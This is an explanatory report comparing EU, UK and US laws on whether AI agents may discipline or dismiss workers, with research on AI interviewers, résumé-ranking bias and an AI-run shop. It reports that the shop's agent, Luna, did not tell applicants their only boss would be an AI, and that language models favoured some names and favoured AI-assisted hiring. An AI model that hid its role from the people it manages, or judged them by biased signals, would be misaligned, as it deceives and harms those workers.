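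Simet and Bacciarelli cite a Human Rights Watch survey in Texas to show why such rules matter. Nearly a third of the platform workers surveyed said that an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared. The survey relied on Texas workers' own accounts, so it doesn't measure how often European platforms make mistakes, but it suggests that many deactivations are errors that a person could have caught earlier.

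### Only four countries met the deadline

Each member state has to write a directive into national law, whereas the GDPR binds companies directly. The deadline for this directive was 2 December 2026, and Stawiska (2026) reports in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* that only four of the 27 states met it. Simet and Bacciarelli report that Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had passed their laws by 1 December, and Haász (2026) adds Lithuania in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*.

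France's labour minister had already announced that the country would be late, and eight states, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft. In Germany, the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the federal states, had urged the government to present a bill in time. It had also suggested that food-delivery platforms should have to employ their riders directly. Bronowicka and Kocher (2026), who describe this suggestion in *Employees without Employers*, support a ban on subcontracted riders. Subcontracting affects who must answer for an algorithm's decisions, because the company that employs the rider may have no control over the app.

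A courier in Berlin therefore cannot yet enforce Article 10 against a private platform. German judges must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, and the GDPR still applies, though with exceptions. The Commission can take late governments to the Court of Justice, which fined Germany €34 million in 2025 for delaying a directive on whistle-blowers. Simet and Bacciarelli want the Commission to start proceedings promptly. On the day of the deadline, the Commission asked states to act "swiftly, fully and effectively" (The Brussels Times, *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive*, 2026). Unions fear that some governments will use the new laws to weaken existing protections for workers. The European Trade Union Confederation published an article-by-article guide by Wray (2026) with dos and don'ts for national lawmakers.

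### The AI Act and human oversight

The AI Act covers ordinary workplaces as well as platforms. It classifies most employment uses of AI as high-risk and requires companies to arrange for people to oversee them, but it doesn't reserve any decision about workers for people.

The high-risk list includes AI for recruiting, such as software that filters applications or evaluates candidates. It also includes AI that makes decisions about the terms of work, promotion or dismissal, allocates tasks based on people's behaviour or personal traits, or monitors and evaluates performance. A program that gives heavy parcels to the fastest workers is on the list, but one that gives the next parcel to the nearest free worker probably isn't, because it uses only people's locations. The Act exempts systems that do only narrow or preparatory tasks, unless they profile people, so an employer cannot use this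 exemption for software that scores its staff.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of an AI system, usually the vendor, to design it so that people can understand its limits, guard against trusting it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Article 26 requires the employer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The employer must also tell workers and their representatives about the system before using it, and tell people when it helps make decisions about them. Under Article 86, a person can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role in a decision that significantly harms them.

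The AI Act would allow the warehouse's AI agent to dismiss Ana by itself, provided a trained overseer could stop it. The GDPR would still forbid the dismissal unless an exception applied, because it restricts when software may decide alone. The AI Act instead sets out what the people around the software must be able to do.

Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, a company that takes an AI system not meant for high-risk uses and puts it to one can legally become its provider, with all of a provider's duties. This could happen to a firm that has a general office agent rank staff for redundancy. The firm would then have to produce the technical documentation, risk management and oversight design that the original vendor would otherwise supply, which few employers could do.

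The high-risk rules were originally to apply from 2 August 2026, but the 2026 amendments delayed those for employment uses until 2 December 2027. The Commission had proposed a delay in another part of the Digital Omnibus, and the Council adopted its position on 13 March 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Council adopted general approach on proposal for Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* (2026). Until the rules apply, employers in the EU need not appoint overseers under Article 26, and workers have to rely mainly on the GDPR.

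The ban on inferring emotions at work has applied since February 2025. A call centre may not use AI to judge from an employee's voice whether they are bored or angry, although employers may use AI to detect a driver's tiredness for safety reasons. The Commission's guidelines limit the ban to inferences from biometric data, such as faces, voices and heartbeats. The AI Act therefore probably allows software that analyses the tone of employees' emails, which an OECD survey of managers found in use, though platforms may not use it on their workers. Companies that break the ban risk fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover.

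Aloisi and De Stefano point to another gap in the Act, which doesn't cover tools outside its definition of AI. The warehouse's scoring rule is an example, because it is a formula people wrote and needs no AI. An employer could move the rule from the AI agent into an ordinary program, and Ana would receive the same warnings with fewer rights under the Act. The GDPR would still apply, because it covers any automated processing.

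### Britain's wider permission

British employers now have more freedom to automate decisions than those in the EU. In February 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of Britain's version of the GDPR. Companies may now let software make significant decisions about people on its own without qualifying for one of the old exceptions, as long as they have an ordinary legal ground for using the data, such as a legitimate business interest.

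In return, the company must tell the worker about the decision, let them comment on it and contest it, and give them access to a person who can intervene. If it doesn't, the worker can complain to the regulator or sue for compensation. The older, stricter approach still applies to sensitive data, so a significant decision based even partly on health information or union membership needs explicit consent or a legal basis in the public interest.

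The Act also defines a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement". Anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision was based on profiling. A manager who signs whatever a score suggests would have trouble meeting that test. The Court of Justice's *SCHUFA* ruling came after Britain left the EU, so it does not bind British courts, but judges may take it into account. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful, so the test could change without a new Act of Parliament.

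British data protection law would now allow the warehouse to dismiss Ana without involving a manager, provided it told her, gave her the safeguards and did not base the decision on her health. But the law of unfair dismissal hasn't changed, so the company could comply with the 2025 Act and still lose under the *Alidair* test of honest and reasonable belief. Workers without enough service to claim unfair dismissal have less protection, because they may have only data protection and discrimination law to rely on.

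British ministers defended the change as a way to let companies use new technology while keeping protection for individuals. The Trades Union Congress, Britain's federation of unions, wants tighter rules, and its model bill of 2024 would give workers a right to human review of high-risk decisions. The two positions differ mainly over timing. Under the 2025 Act a worker can already get a person to intervene, but has to ask, and may already have lost the job. Workers who fear for their jobs, or who don't know that software made the decision, often won't ask.

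### The proposed Quality Jobs Act

The European Commission is preparing a law for conventional employment, the Quality Jobs Act. On 20 July 2026 it opened the second of the two consultations with unions and employers that the EU treaties require for laws on social policy. The first covers whether to act, and the second covers the law's content. money.ro's *UE pregătește noi reguli pentru piața muncii* (2026) describes a planned chapter on managing staff with AI and algorithms, alongside rules on telework and the right to disconnect outside working hours. The Commission's general aim, according to its *Future of Work in Europe*, is that algorithmic management should be transparent and subject to human oversight.

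Human oversight could be as strict as Article 10 of the Platform Work Directive or as loose as Article 14 of the AI Act. In December 2025 the European Parliament asked for the stricter kind, with people taking the final decisions on hiring, dismissal, contract renewal, pay and discipline. Parliament's list goes further than the directive's, which leaves out hiring and most decisions about pay.

When Aloisi and De Stefano published their article on 30 November 2026, the Commission had not yet adopted a proposal. Executive Vice-President Roxana Mînzatu hoped it would in early December. The Parliament and the Council would then have to agree on a text. The Platform Work Directive took almost five years from the Commission's proposal in December 2021 to the deadline for national laws. At the same pace, employees in ordinary jobs would wait until the end of 2031.

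Susanna Salovaara heads FinUnions, the Brussels office of two Finnish union confederations. She fears that the political climate will weaken the EU's new rules, Demokraatti reported in *Pomoni on algoritmi* (2026). FinUnions also wrote in *Komission työohjelma painottaa edelleen kilpailukykyä ja sääntelyn purkamista* (2026) that the Commission's work programme contains few binding proposals that matter to workers.

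BusinessEurope, the main confederation of European employers, opposes new legislation on algorithmic management. It argues that the GDPR, the AI Act and existing labour law already cover the subject, and that more rules would discourage companies from adopting useful technology. The European Economic and Social Committee, an advisory body that includes employers and unions, took a middle position in March 2026, calling for AI that strengthens workers' rights and also supports a competitive economy (EESC, 2026).

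The employers' argument is fairly strong for dismissals, which the GDPR, national dismissal law and soon the AI Act all regulate, but much weaker for the pace and organisation of work. Aloisi and De Stefano point out that a system can comply with data protection rules while imposing unreasonable targets, unfair schedules and excessive pressure. Even if a person with full information and authority approved Ana's target of 100 items an hour every Monday, working at that pace would still hurt her hand. Discrimination law can fill part of this gap. Simet and Bacciarelli cite a court in Bologna that ruled against the delivery company Deliveroo in 2020 because its system reduced riders' access to shifts if they had missed work, even through illness or a strike. But the riders first had to find out how the ranking worked and go to court.

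Aloisi and De Stefano therefore want the Quality Jobs Act to do more than reserve decisions for people. Employers would have to assess the risks to health, equality and union rights before introducing a system and for as long as they use it. They would have to suspend systems that cause harm, and would stay responsible for software bought from vendors. Workers would have an enforceable right to a review by an independent person. Aloisi and De Stefano also want unions to negotiate over the choice and design of systems, because workers who hear about a system shortly before its installation have no real influence.

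They cite an OECD experiment in three German firms as evidence that this need not be costly. Consulting workers there preserved the productivity gains from new technology and improved job quality. Three firms in a country with a long tradition of works councils are a narrow basis for a rule covering the whole EU, but the experiment counts against the assumption that consultation mainly slows companies down.

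### The laws compared, decision by decision

The table assumes that no person takes a meaningful part in the decision. The Platform Work Directive applies only to platforms, and only once a member state has written it into national law. The rules in the AI Act column start in December 2027, except the ban on inferring emotions, which already applies.

| Decision | GDPR (EU) | Platform Work Directive | AI Act | UK law since 2026 |
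|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject an applicant | Forbidden unless an exception applies; necessity is plausible with very many applicants | Not reserved for a person | High-risk: trained people must oversee it | Allowed with safeguards |
| Allocate tasks and shifts | Forbidden without an exception if the effect is significant, as in the Amsterdam cases on rides | Allowed; the worker can ask for an explanation and a review | High-risk if it depends on behaviour or personal traits | Allowed; safeguards apply if the effect is significant |
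| Score performance | Can count as a decision if another company draws strongly on the score; less clear within one company | Allowed, with limits on the data used | High-risk | Allowed; safeguards apply if the score amounts to a significant decision |
| Infer emotions | Subject to strict rules on biometric and health data | Forbidden | Forbidden from biometric data, except for medical or safety reasons | No specific ban; data protection rules apply |
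| Change pay | Usually forbidden unless an exception applies | Allowed unless as harmful as a suspension; written reasons for refusing payment | High-risk if it affects the terms of work | Allowed with safeguards; the contract still binds the employer |
| Issue a warning | Unsettled; more likely forbidden if it leads towards dismissal | Reserved for a person only if as harmful as a suspension | Probably high-risk | Allowed; safeguards apply if the effect is significant |
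| Suspend or dismiss | Forbidden unless an exception applies, which is unlikely | Only a human being may decide | High-risk | Allowed with safeguards, but the worker may still win an unfair dismissal claim |

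## Which decisions do American laws reserve for people?

American employers usually need no permission to let software dismiss someone on its own, whereas employers in the EU need an exception. Every state except Montana treats a job without a fixed term as employment at will, which means that either side can end it at any time, with or without a reason. Because the employer doesn't need a reason, an AI agent can by default decide who loses their job, as long as the result breaks no other law.

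### What employment at will leaves open

The other laws mostly forbid particular reasons for dismissal. An employer may not dismiss people because of their race, sex, religion or disability, because they organised a union, or because they reported a safety hazard. In most states, an employer also may not dismiss people for refusing to break the law. Union agreements usually require just cause, and many public employees have a right to a hearing before dismissal. Almost none of these rules requires a person to make the decision.

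The argument from *Burchell*, that nobody at the company believed the worker was at fault, therefore does not help an American worker. But an employer that needed no reason to dismiss a worker normally has to give a lawful one if she sues for discrimination and can show that she did her job properly and that similar colleagues kept theirs. A company that cannot explain why its software picked her is then in a weak position.

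### California's ban on relying solely on a system

California is the first state to change the default for discipline and dismissal. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. Two weeks before he signed it, Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) wrote in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* that no other state had a ban like the one in the bill.

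The Act, which GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) reproduces in full, covers "automated decision systems". These are processes derived from machine learning, statistics, data analytics or AI that produce a score, classification or recommendation, assist or replace a person's discretion, and materially affect people. This definition is wider than the EU AI Act's, because data analytics need not involve AI. It excludes calculators, databases, and tools that manage identity and access.

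Those exclusions may leave out a case that was used to explain the need for the Act. The Senate Committee on Labor, Public Employment and Retirement's *SB 947* (2026), an analysis of an early draft, describes the case of a Mr Diallo, which the BBC reported in 2018. His manager had lost his own job without renewing Diallo's contract in a new computer system. The system cancelled Diallo's entry pass and then his logins, and guards walked him out. His new manager could not stop it, and Diallo lost three weeks' pay. The exclusions may apply because the system only followed a lapsed record and much of what it did was manage access.

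For systems that do count, the rules depend on how far the employer relies on them:

- An employer may not rely solely on a system to discipline or dismiss an employee.
- An employer that relies primarily on a system's output must direct a person to corroborate the decision.
- An employer that gives the output less weight than that has no duty to corroborate it.

The Act does not define "solely" or "primarily". *California Set to Restrict AI Use in the Workplace*, by the law firm Fisher Phillips, pointed out that an earlier bill also drew no clear line between the two. A sensible reading is that an employer relies solely on a system if no person contributes to the decision, and primarily if a person contributes but the system's output counts for more than everything else combined. Under that reading, an employer whose manager presses "confirm" without looking at the case has relied solely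 on the system, because the manager contributed nothing.

The Act does not cover hiring, pay, promotion, shifts or task allocation in this way. For those, it only bans certain uses of a system. An employer may not use one to break labour, safety or civil rights law, to infer whether an employee belongs to a protected group, or to "predict and take adverse action against" workers for exercising their legal rights. The word "and" weakens the last ban. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026) mentions a product called Perceptryx, which analyses staff surveys and personnel data and produces a "Union Vulnerability Index" for groups and locations. Read literally, the Act lets an employer calculate such an index as long as the employer does not use it to act against anybody, though federal labour law may already forbid some of this.

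### What the reviewer has to corroborate

The person who corroborates a decision may use the data that went into the system's output, or other relevant information. The Act lists supervisors' evaluations, personnel files, the employee's work, peer reviews and witness interviews, which can include online customer reviews. *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026), from the employer law firm CDF Labor Law, advises that a manager will need to go through the whole list. That is prudent, but the Act says only that the information "may include" these things.

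If the employer cannot corroborate the output, or the reviewer concludes that it is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it to discipline or dismiss a worker. This gives an honest reviewer real power, but someone who checks a score against the log that produced it will usually conclude that the score is right. The Act sets no minimum time for the review and, unlike the EU's Platform Work Directive, does not specifically protect reviewers who disagree with the system.

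### Notice and enforcement

An employer that relied primarily on a system must tell the employee so in a separate, plain-language notice when it announces the decision. The notice must also say that a person reviewed the decision and corroborated the output, name a human contact, and state that the employer may not retaliate. The employee can then ask for a meaningful description of their data that the system used. Because the notice comes with the decision, the employee has no guaranteed chance to object beforehand.

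Each violation carries a civil penalty of $500, which is less than most full-time workers in California earn in a week. But if an AI agent issued 100 warnings a week on its own and each counted as a violation, the company would owe $50,000 a week. The early drafts did not say whether the $500 applied to each violation, and legislators clarified this after committee staff suggested it.

The state's Labor Commissioner, the attorney general and local prosecutors may enforce the Act. Once they show that an employer used a system to make a disciplinary decision, the burden of proof shifts to the employer, which must prove that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. An employer that keeps no records of its reviews would struggle to prove either. The clause mistakenly refers to a "disciplinary or deactivation decision" where the rest of the Act says "disciplinary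 or termination". An employer could argue that the burden therefore doesn't shift in dismissal cases, but a judge would probably reject the argument because the same sentence also mentions termination.

The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026) confirms that employees cannot sue under the Act (SB 947) themselves. They may still be able to use California's Private Attorneys General Act, which lets workers sue on the state's behalf for many civil penalties in the Labor Code. SB 947 is part of the Labor Code and does not exclude such suits, but courts may have to decide whether that is enough to allow them.

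A union and an employer can opt out through a collective agreement that explicitly waives the Act, sets wages and working conditions, and "provides protection from algorithmic management". The Act doesn't specify how much protection is enough. Unionized workers give up less under a waiver than other workers would, because they can usually still rely on just-cause protections. The Act also exempts some systems that federal rules or contracts require for aircraft development and defence work.

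### What legislators dropped

Newsom had vetoed a first version, SB 7, in October 2025. According to HR Dive, he said it imposed "unfocused notification requirements" even on harmless tools. He also objected to its limit on using customer ratings, and wanted to see first how new state privacy rules would work. McNerney, the senator behind both bills, left the advance notices out of SB 947. The table compares the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 7* (2025) with three versions of SB 947, which appear in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) or the committee analyses.

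| | SB 7, vetoed 2025 | SB 947, March 2026 | SB 947, June 2026 | SB 947 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person must review if the system | is the primary basis | assists at all | is the primary basis | is the primary basis |
| Reviewer's task | Review the output and any other relevant information | Investigate independently | Investigate independently | Corroborate, if need be from the system's own data |
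| Who is protected | Employees and contractors | Employees and contractors | Employees and contractors | Employees only |
| Advance notice to workers | Yes | No | No | No |
| Predicting workers' behaviour | Allowed within limits | Banned | Banned for employment decisions | Allowed within limits |
| Worker's access to data | Copy of 12 months' data | Copy of 12 months' data | Copy of 12 months' data | Description of the data |
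| Workers can sue | No | Yes | No | No |
| Employer must prove it complied | No | No | No | Yes |

The most important change came between late June and the final votes at the end of August, when legislators dropped the requirement that a human reviewer "conduct an independent investigation" and compile supporting information. Instead, the reviewer had to corroborate the decision, and could do so with the same data that the system had used. Corroboration from the same data mostly confirms that the system calculated correctly, while an independent investigation can show that accurate data led to an unfair conclusion.

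In the same round of amendments, legislators removed independent contractors from SB 947, along with the word "deactivation", which means closing a worker's account on an app. SB 947 therefore protects only employees, and most drivers for ride-hailing and delivery apps in California are contractors. California's approach is almost the reverse of the EU's, where the Platform Work Directive requires a person to decide dismissals only on platforms.

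The final Act is stronger than SB 7 in some respects. SB 7 told the reviewer to look at other information "if any", but only SB 947 forbids the employer to use an output that the reviewer thought was wrong. SB 947 also shifts the burden of proof, which SB 7 did not, and this may help the authorities more than the $500 penalty.

### The case for the Act and the case against

The California Federation of Labor Unions, which sponsored the bill, argued that employers already let software discipline people without human oversight. It cited the unreliable ResumeBuilder.com survey, but it also gave better examples. Amazon Flex drivers, who deliver parcels as contractors, can lose their accounts automatically after late deliveries, even if a locked gate or a traffic jam caused the delay. Nurses who find shifts through the app ShiftKey receive different pay for similar work because an algorithm sets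 their rates. But the final Act would not help most of these people, since it excludes contractors and does not regulate pay.

The California Chamber of Commerce and other business groups said that the bill would raise costs, expose small firms to lawsuits and discourage tools that could reduce bias. Their best argument was that the March draft treated a system that contributed 1 per cent of a decision like one that contributed 99 per cent, because it required a full investigation whenever a system "assists". They also warned that a ban on predicting behaviour would cover software that banks use to detect fraud, and that handing over investigation files could expose confidential witnesses. Uber and Lyft objected that the state already had separate rules on drivers' appeals. Cities and counties doubted that they had misused such systems.

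Legislators met most of these objections, but employers opposed the bill to the end. Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) reports that the Chamber still cited compliance costs and penalties. In *Legislature Passes Workplace Technology Restraints, Tech Displacement Notice Bills* (2026), the California Farm Bureau complained that the bill targeted low-risk systems. The cost argument is now hard to sustain, because a manager who already reads a file before dismissing someone has little to add except a notice. Employers have a better complaint about the vagueness of "primarily", because they cannot be sure in advance when the duties start and have to prove their case if they guess wrong.

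The Act also fits oddly with employment at will. A California manager may still dismiss someone on a whim, but not because of an accurate score that nobody checked. This makes sense if the aim is to limit large-scale mistakes, since a faulty system can affect thousands of people and a whim affects only one. It makes less sense as a guarantee of fairness, because the reviewer only has to confirm the system's output and need not consider the dismissal fair.

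Politics also played a part in the signing. Union leaders had told Newsom that his decisions on nine AI bills would affect their support if he ran for president, and they won on seven of them (Johnson, 2026, *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*).

### Other rules in California

California already limited automated management through Civil Rights Council regulations that took effect on 1 October 2025. They apply the state's discrimination law to automated decision systems used in hiring as well as dismissal, and require employers to keep the relevant data for four years. An employer's testing for bias, or its failure to test, can count as evidence in a lawsuit. The regulations don't require a person to make the decisions.

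The privacy rules that Newsom mentioned in his veto come closer to reserving decisions for people. From 1 January 2027, larger businesses that let technology replace a person in significant decisions, including dismissal, must notify workers in advance and either let them opt out or let them appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. Human involvement counts only if the reviewer understands the output, considers other relevant information and has authority to change the result. This standard is stricter than corroboration under SB 947, which leaves the privacy rules in force. Newsom signed the Act three months before the rules he had wanted to test began to apply to automated decisions.

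On the same day, he signed a ban on AI surveillance tools that infer employees' emotions or collect data from their nervous systems, with an exception for safety. Johnson quotes Nicolle Pillion, who answers patients' calls at the health provider Kaiser Permanente. Because her voice is hoarse, she has struggled with software that scores her empathy. According to the Farm Bureau, employees can sue under the ban. They have no direct right to sue under SB 947, however, if a program dismisses them.

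The most relevant older law for a warehouse is the 2021 statute on quotas. Employers must describe each quota to workers in writing, and may not enforce one that prevents breaks, bathroom use or compliance with safety law. This applies whether a manager or an AI agent sets the quota.

### Ana's dismissal in California

Suppose Ana's warehouse is in California, she has no union, and the AI agent dismisses her in autumn 2027 as already described.

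The Labor Commissioner would first ask whether the system counts as an automated decision system. The Act very probably applies, because the AI agent did more than divide 70 items by 100, which the company might call a calculator's work. The agent also chose the target of 100, issued the warnings and prepared the file, and the score replaced a supervisor's judgement of Ana's work.

The three warnings are the clearest violations. No person took part in them, and they were disciplinary because they led to dismissal. The company's managers had approved a rule to warn everyone below 85 per cent, but nobody had decided to warn Ana. The company could not rely on that rule as a defence, because SB 947, unlike the law on Australia's disability scheme, does not let anyone decide a whole class of cases in advance.

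The dismissal is harder, because the manager had the file for twenty seconds. If he added nothing, the company relied solely on the system. If his part counts, the company relied primarily on the system and must show that he corroborated the decision. The AI agent's three warnings can't corroborate its recommendation to dismiss, since all of them rest on the same score. The company would probably lose on these facts. It would also have broken the notice rules if it told Ana nothing about the system's part.

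The penalties could come to $2,500, with $500 for each warning, $500 for the dismissal and $500 for the missing notice. CDF Labor Law expects that the Labor Commissioner could also order reinstatement. The Act mentions temporary relief, court orders and punitive damages, but contains little about how an employee gets her job back.

Suppose the company had been slightly more careful. A supervisor had reviewed each warning, and the manager had opened the scanner log, seen that Ana had moved about 70 items an hour for three weeks, confirmed the score and sent her the notice. The company would have a good argument that it had complied, even though nobody had asked about her hand. Under the June draft, the manager would have had to investigate independently, and one conversation with Ana or her supervisor would have revealed the injury.

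If Ana had told the AI agent that her hand hurt, the company's data would include her reply, and a manager who read it could hardly call the score complete. Other laws would then help her more than SB 947. A hand injury that limits her work may count as a disability in California, which sets no minimum duration but excludes mild and temporary complaints. If it did count, the employer would have to discuss adjustments with her, and she could sue if it did not. She could also use the quota law if she had kept up the pace by skipping breaks. SB 947 also bans using a system to break either law.

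### Illinois, Colorado and New York City

Other American rules mostly require employers to tell people about a system or check it for bias. Since 1 January 2026, an amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act has barred employers from using AI in ways that have the effect of discriminating in recruitment, promotion, discipline or dismissal. Employers also may not use postcodes as a stand-in for race or another protected characteristic, and they must tell employees when they use AI in these decisions. An AI agent in Illinois may still dismiss a worker without a person's involvement, provided the company tells employees it uses AI and the system does not discriminate.

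Colorado passed a broader law on high-risk AI in 2024. It would have required employers to manage the risk of discrimination and to offer an appeal, with human review where technically feasible. Legislators postponed it from February to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower law that starts in January 2027. The new law focuses on notice, explanations, correcting data and human review after an adverse decision. Like the British rules, it allows software to make the initial decision.

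New York City has required annual bias audits of automated hiring and promotion tools since 2023, but the rule doesn't cover dismissals. An independent auditor has to compare how the tool treats men and women and different racial groups, and the employer must publish a summary. The rule applies if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it override conclusions from other factors. California could have defined "primarily" in a similar way. But a company can avoid the audit by stating that its recruiters give the score less weight, which outsiders can hardly check. In December 2025, an audit by the New York State Comptroller found the city's enforcement ineffective. City inspectors had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state auditors found at least 17 possible cases in the same group.

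Texas's more permissive AI law, in force since January 2026, forbids using AI with the intent to discriminate, and a discriminatory effect alone does not prove intent. Legislators in states including New York and Massachusetts have introduced bills closer to California's. In a statement that the California Federation of Labor Unions (2026) published, Chrissy Lynch, who heads the Massachusetts labour federation, urged her state to follow California.

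### Can Washington override the states?

Congress has never passed a law on who may decide a dismissal. The No Robot Bosses Act, which Democratic senators introduced in 2023, would have banned employers from relying solely on automated systems for employment decisions, but it never became law. Since then, federal efforts have aimed mainly at stopping states from regulating AI.

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state laws that regulate AI or "automated decision systems". The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states' broadband funding. The department joined a lawsuit by the AI company xAI against Colorado's original law in April 2026, shortly before the state replaced it. The White House has also asked Congress to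 override state laws it considers too burdensome.

An executive order cannot repeal a state law. Congress can override state laws, and federal agencies sometimes can if Congress has given them the power. Congress had passed no comprehensive AI rules by the time Newsom signed SB 947. The day before, Trump had announced a voluntary accord under which technology companies would police themselves. Newsom told reporters that states had to do more "in the absence of federal leadership", as quoted in ABC News' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026).

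The effect of any federal law would depend heavily on its wording. The 2025 proposal would have blocked SB 947 because the Act regulates automated decision systems by name, but it would have left in place many general laws that treat software and people alike. If Congress passed something similar before July 2027, an AI agent could again dismiss Ana without any person taking part, and she would have to rely on the disability and quota laws.

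## How well do AI systems and their human reviewers decide about workers?

Research, mostly on hiring, has found that two assumptions about AI decisions do not hold in general. Rules such as California's SB 947 and the EU's AI Act assume that a person who checks an AI system's output will often notice its errors. Employers who automate decisions assume that the system decides at least as well as a manager would.

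### Which decisions can anyone check?

We can check whether a decision was right only if we later learn the right answer. For some decisions about workers, this happens quickly. If an AI agent records that a cashier arrived late, a manager can check the door log the same day. If a recruiter hires someone expecting them to stay, the employer can see from payroll records within months whether they did.

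For other decisions, the employer may never learn whether it decided correctly. An employer that promotes one of two colleagues for her potential will see how she does in the new job, but not how the other would have done. It also doesn't see how rejected applicants or dismissed workers would have done. A company that has dismissed a cashier for theft usually stops investigating, so if he was innocent, it rarely finds out.

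| Decision | What could show that it was wrong | When |
|---|---|---|
| Record a late arrival | Door log, colleagues, the worker's own account | Within days |
| Score output | A recount of the items, though not the reason for a low count | Within days |
| Hire | Whether the person starts, stays and performs | Months |
| Reject an applicant | Almost nothing, unless another employer's experience comes to light | Probably never |
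| Promote for potential | The promoted person's results, but not those of colleagues passed over | Years |
| Dismiss for misconduct | New evidence, or a hearing that tests the old evidence | Often never |

### AI interviewers

The best evidence for handing part of a manager's work to AI comes from recruitment. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports an experiment at PSG Global Solutions, which recruits call-centre staff in the Philippines for American and European clients. Between March and June 2025, the company received 67,056 eligible applications and randomly assigned each to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI, or a choice between the two. The AI interviewer followed the recruiters' guide and told applicants at the start that it was not human. In all three groups, a human recruiter then reviewed the interview and a standardised test and decided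 whether to offer a job.

| Share of all applicants who | Human interviewer (13,557) | AI interviewer (40,103) |
|---|---|---|
| received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
| started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% |
| were still employed a month later | 4.62% | 5.42% |

For every 1,000 applicants, the AI interviews led to about ten more offers, ten more people starting work and eight more still there after a month. Almost half of the company's recruiters who were surveyed had predicted lower retention, and only 13 per cent had predicted higher retention.

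The AI interviews led to more job offers and more people starting work, but about 82 per cent of those who started were still employed a month later in both groups (626 of 763, and 2,172 of 2,653). In a revised version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) report no decline in the productivity of the people hired.

The transcripts may explain why the AI interviews worked. Half of the AI interviews covered ten or more of the fourteen possible topics, compared with a quarter of the human ones. Human recruiters also ended the conversation early more often. Jabarian and Henkel think the AI's main advantage is consistency. When recruiters each interview in their own way, some of the apparent difference between applicants comes from who interviewed them.

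About 7 per cent of the AI interviews had technical problems, and 5 per cent of applicants ended the interview because they didn't want to talk to a machine. Recruiters also knew which interviews the AI had conducted and scored them higher, so some of the extra offers may reflect more lenient scoring. This is less worrying because most of the extra hires did start work. The jobs were entry-level, and one month is a short test in an industry where, by some estimates, more than half of the staff leave each year. After the study ended, Jabarian accepted an unpaid advisory post at the company.

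The AI interviewer only gathered information, which people then judged. The experiment supports delegating interviews to AI, but it did not test whether AI could also have made the offers.

### Ranking applicants

Results are less reassuring when an AI system judges applicants itself. In 2024, researchers at the University of Washington had three language models rank résumés and varied the names on them. The models favoured names associated with white people 85 per cent of the time and names associated with women 11 per cent. They never favoured a name associated with Black men over one associated with white men.

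Models of this kind convert a job description and each résumé into lists of numbers, then rank the résumés by how closely their numbers match the job's. A name changes the numbers slightly, although it contains no information about skills. Nobody programmed in a preference for certain names, and a recruiter who sees only the final ranking cannot detect one. These models are old, and their scores are poor evidence about products on sale today, so an employer has to test the system it uses.

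Jabarian and Henkel cite other studies with results that favour algorithms. In these, automatic recommendations filled more vacancies in online labour markets, and adding AI to applicant screening made hiring more successful. A system that improves hiring in these ways can still be biased, because success among the people an employer hires does not show whether it wrongly rejected others.

The newest tests also include AI agents that act for applicants. In *When Hiring Becomes Agent-Mediated*, a 2026 paper, a candidate's agent exchanged messages with an employer's agent before the employer's side decided whom to let through. Compared with a single automatic reading of the résumé, the exchange changed which candidates got through as well as how many. It is unknown whether this was an improvement, because the résumés were artificial and no one was interviewed or hired. Some results also went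 in opposite directions with different AI models.

An employer shouldn't rely on a chatbot to settle this question. *BiasLab* (2026) tested which side language models favor on workplace questions, and the models uniformly preferred AI-assisted hiring.

### An AI agent as manager

Trials in which an AI agent manages people day to day are rare and small. The best known is Andon Market, the San Francisco shop that the AI agent Luna runs.

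Luna did some of the job competently, hiring two full-time workers and bargaining over pay. According to Accounting Today's *An AI agent takes over a store and orders too many candles*, Luna offered Felix Johnson, the store lead, $21 an hour, and he negotiated a rate of $24. Johnson considers Luna a decent boss. But Luna also cancelled shifts unexpectedly, and Andon Labs staff had to work out what the workers should receive. SFist (2026) reports that Luna did not schedule anyone for opening day and had to find someone at the last minute. It also did not tell applicants at the start of their interviews that their only boss would be an AI.

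Luna gave warnings and arranged extra training for months before dismissing the worker. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, thought a human boss would probably have acted much sooner, as quoted in The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*. Employment Practices Solutions' *What Happens When AI is in Charge?* (2026), a consultancy's digest of TIME's report, attributes the delay to Luna losing track of its own rules. Workers can't rely on such leniency, because it ends as soon as someone reminds the agent of the rule.

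All of these mistakes concerned timetables, rules and attendance, where people could see what had gone wrong. The trial provides little evidence about harder judgements, such as whether a worker lied. The staff were also protected. Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs formally employs them, guarantees their pay and promised that nobody's livelihood would depend "on an AI's judgment alone". A café that the company runs in Sweden passed a labour inspection, which suggests that its working conditions were lawful but doesn't show that an AI agent manages as well as a person.

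### What accurate monitoring can still do to people

A system can measure workers correctly and still make their jobs worse. Eurofound found a link between automated monitoring and exhaustion in strained jobs, and that link doesn't depend on the program making errors, so accuracy shouldn't be the only test.

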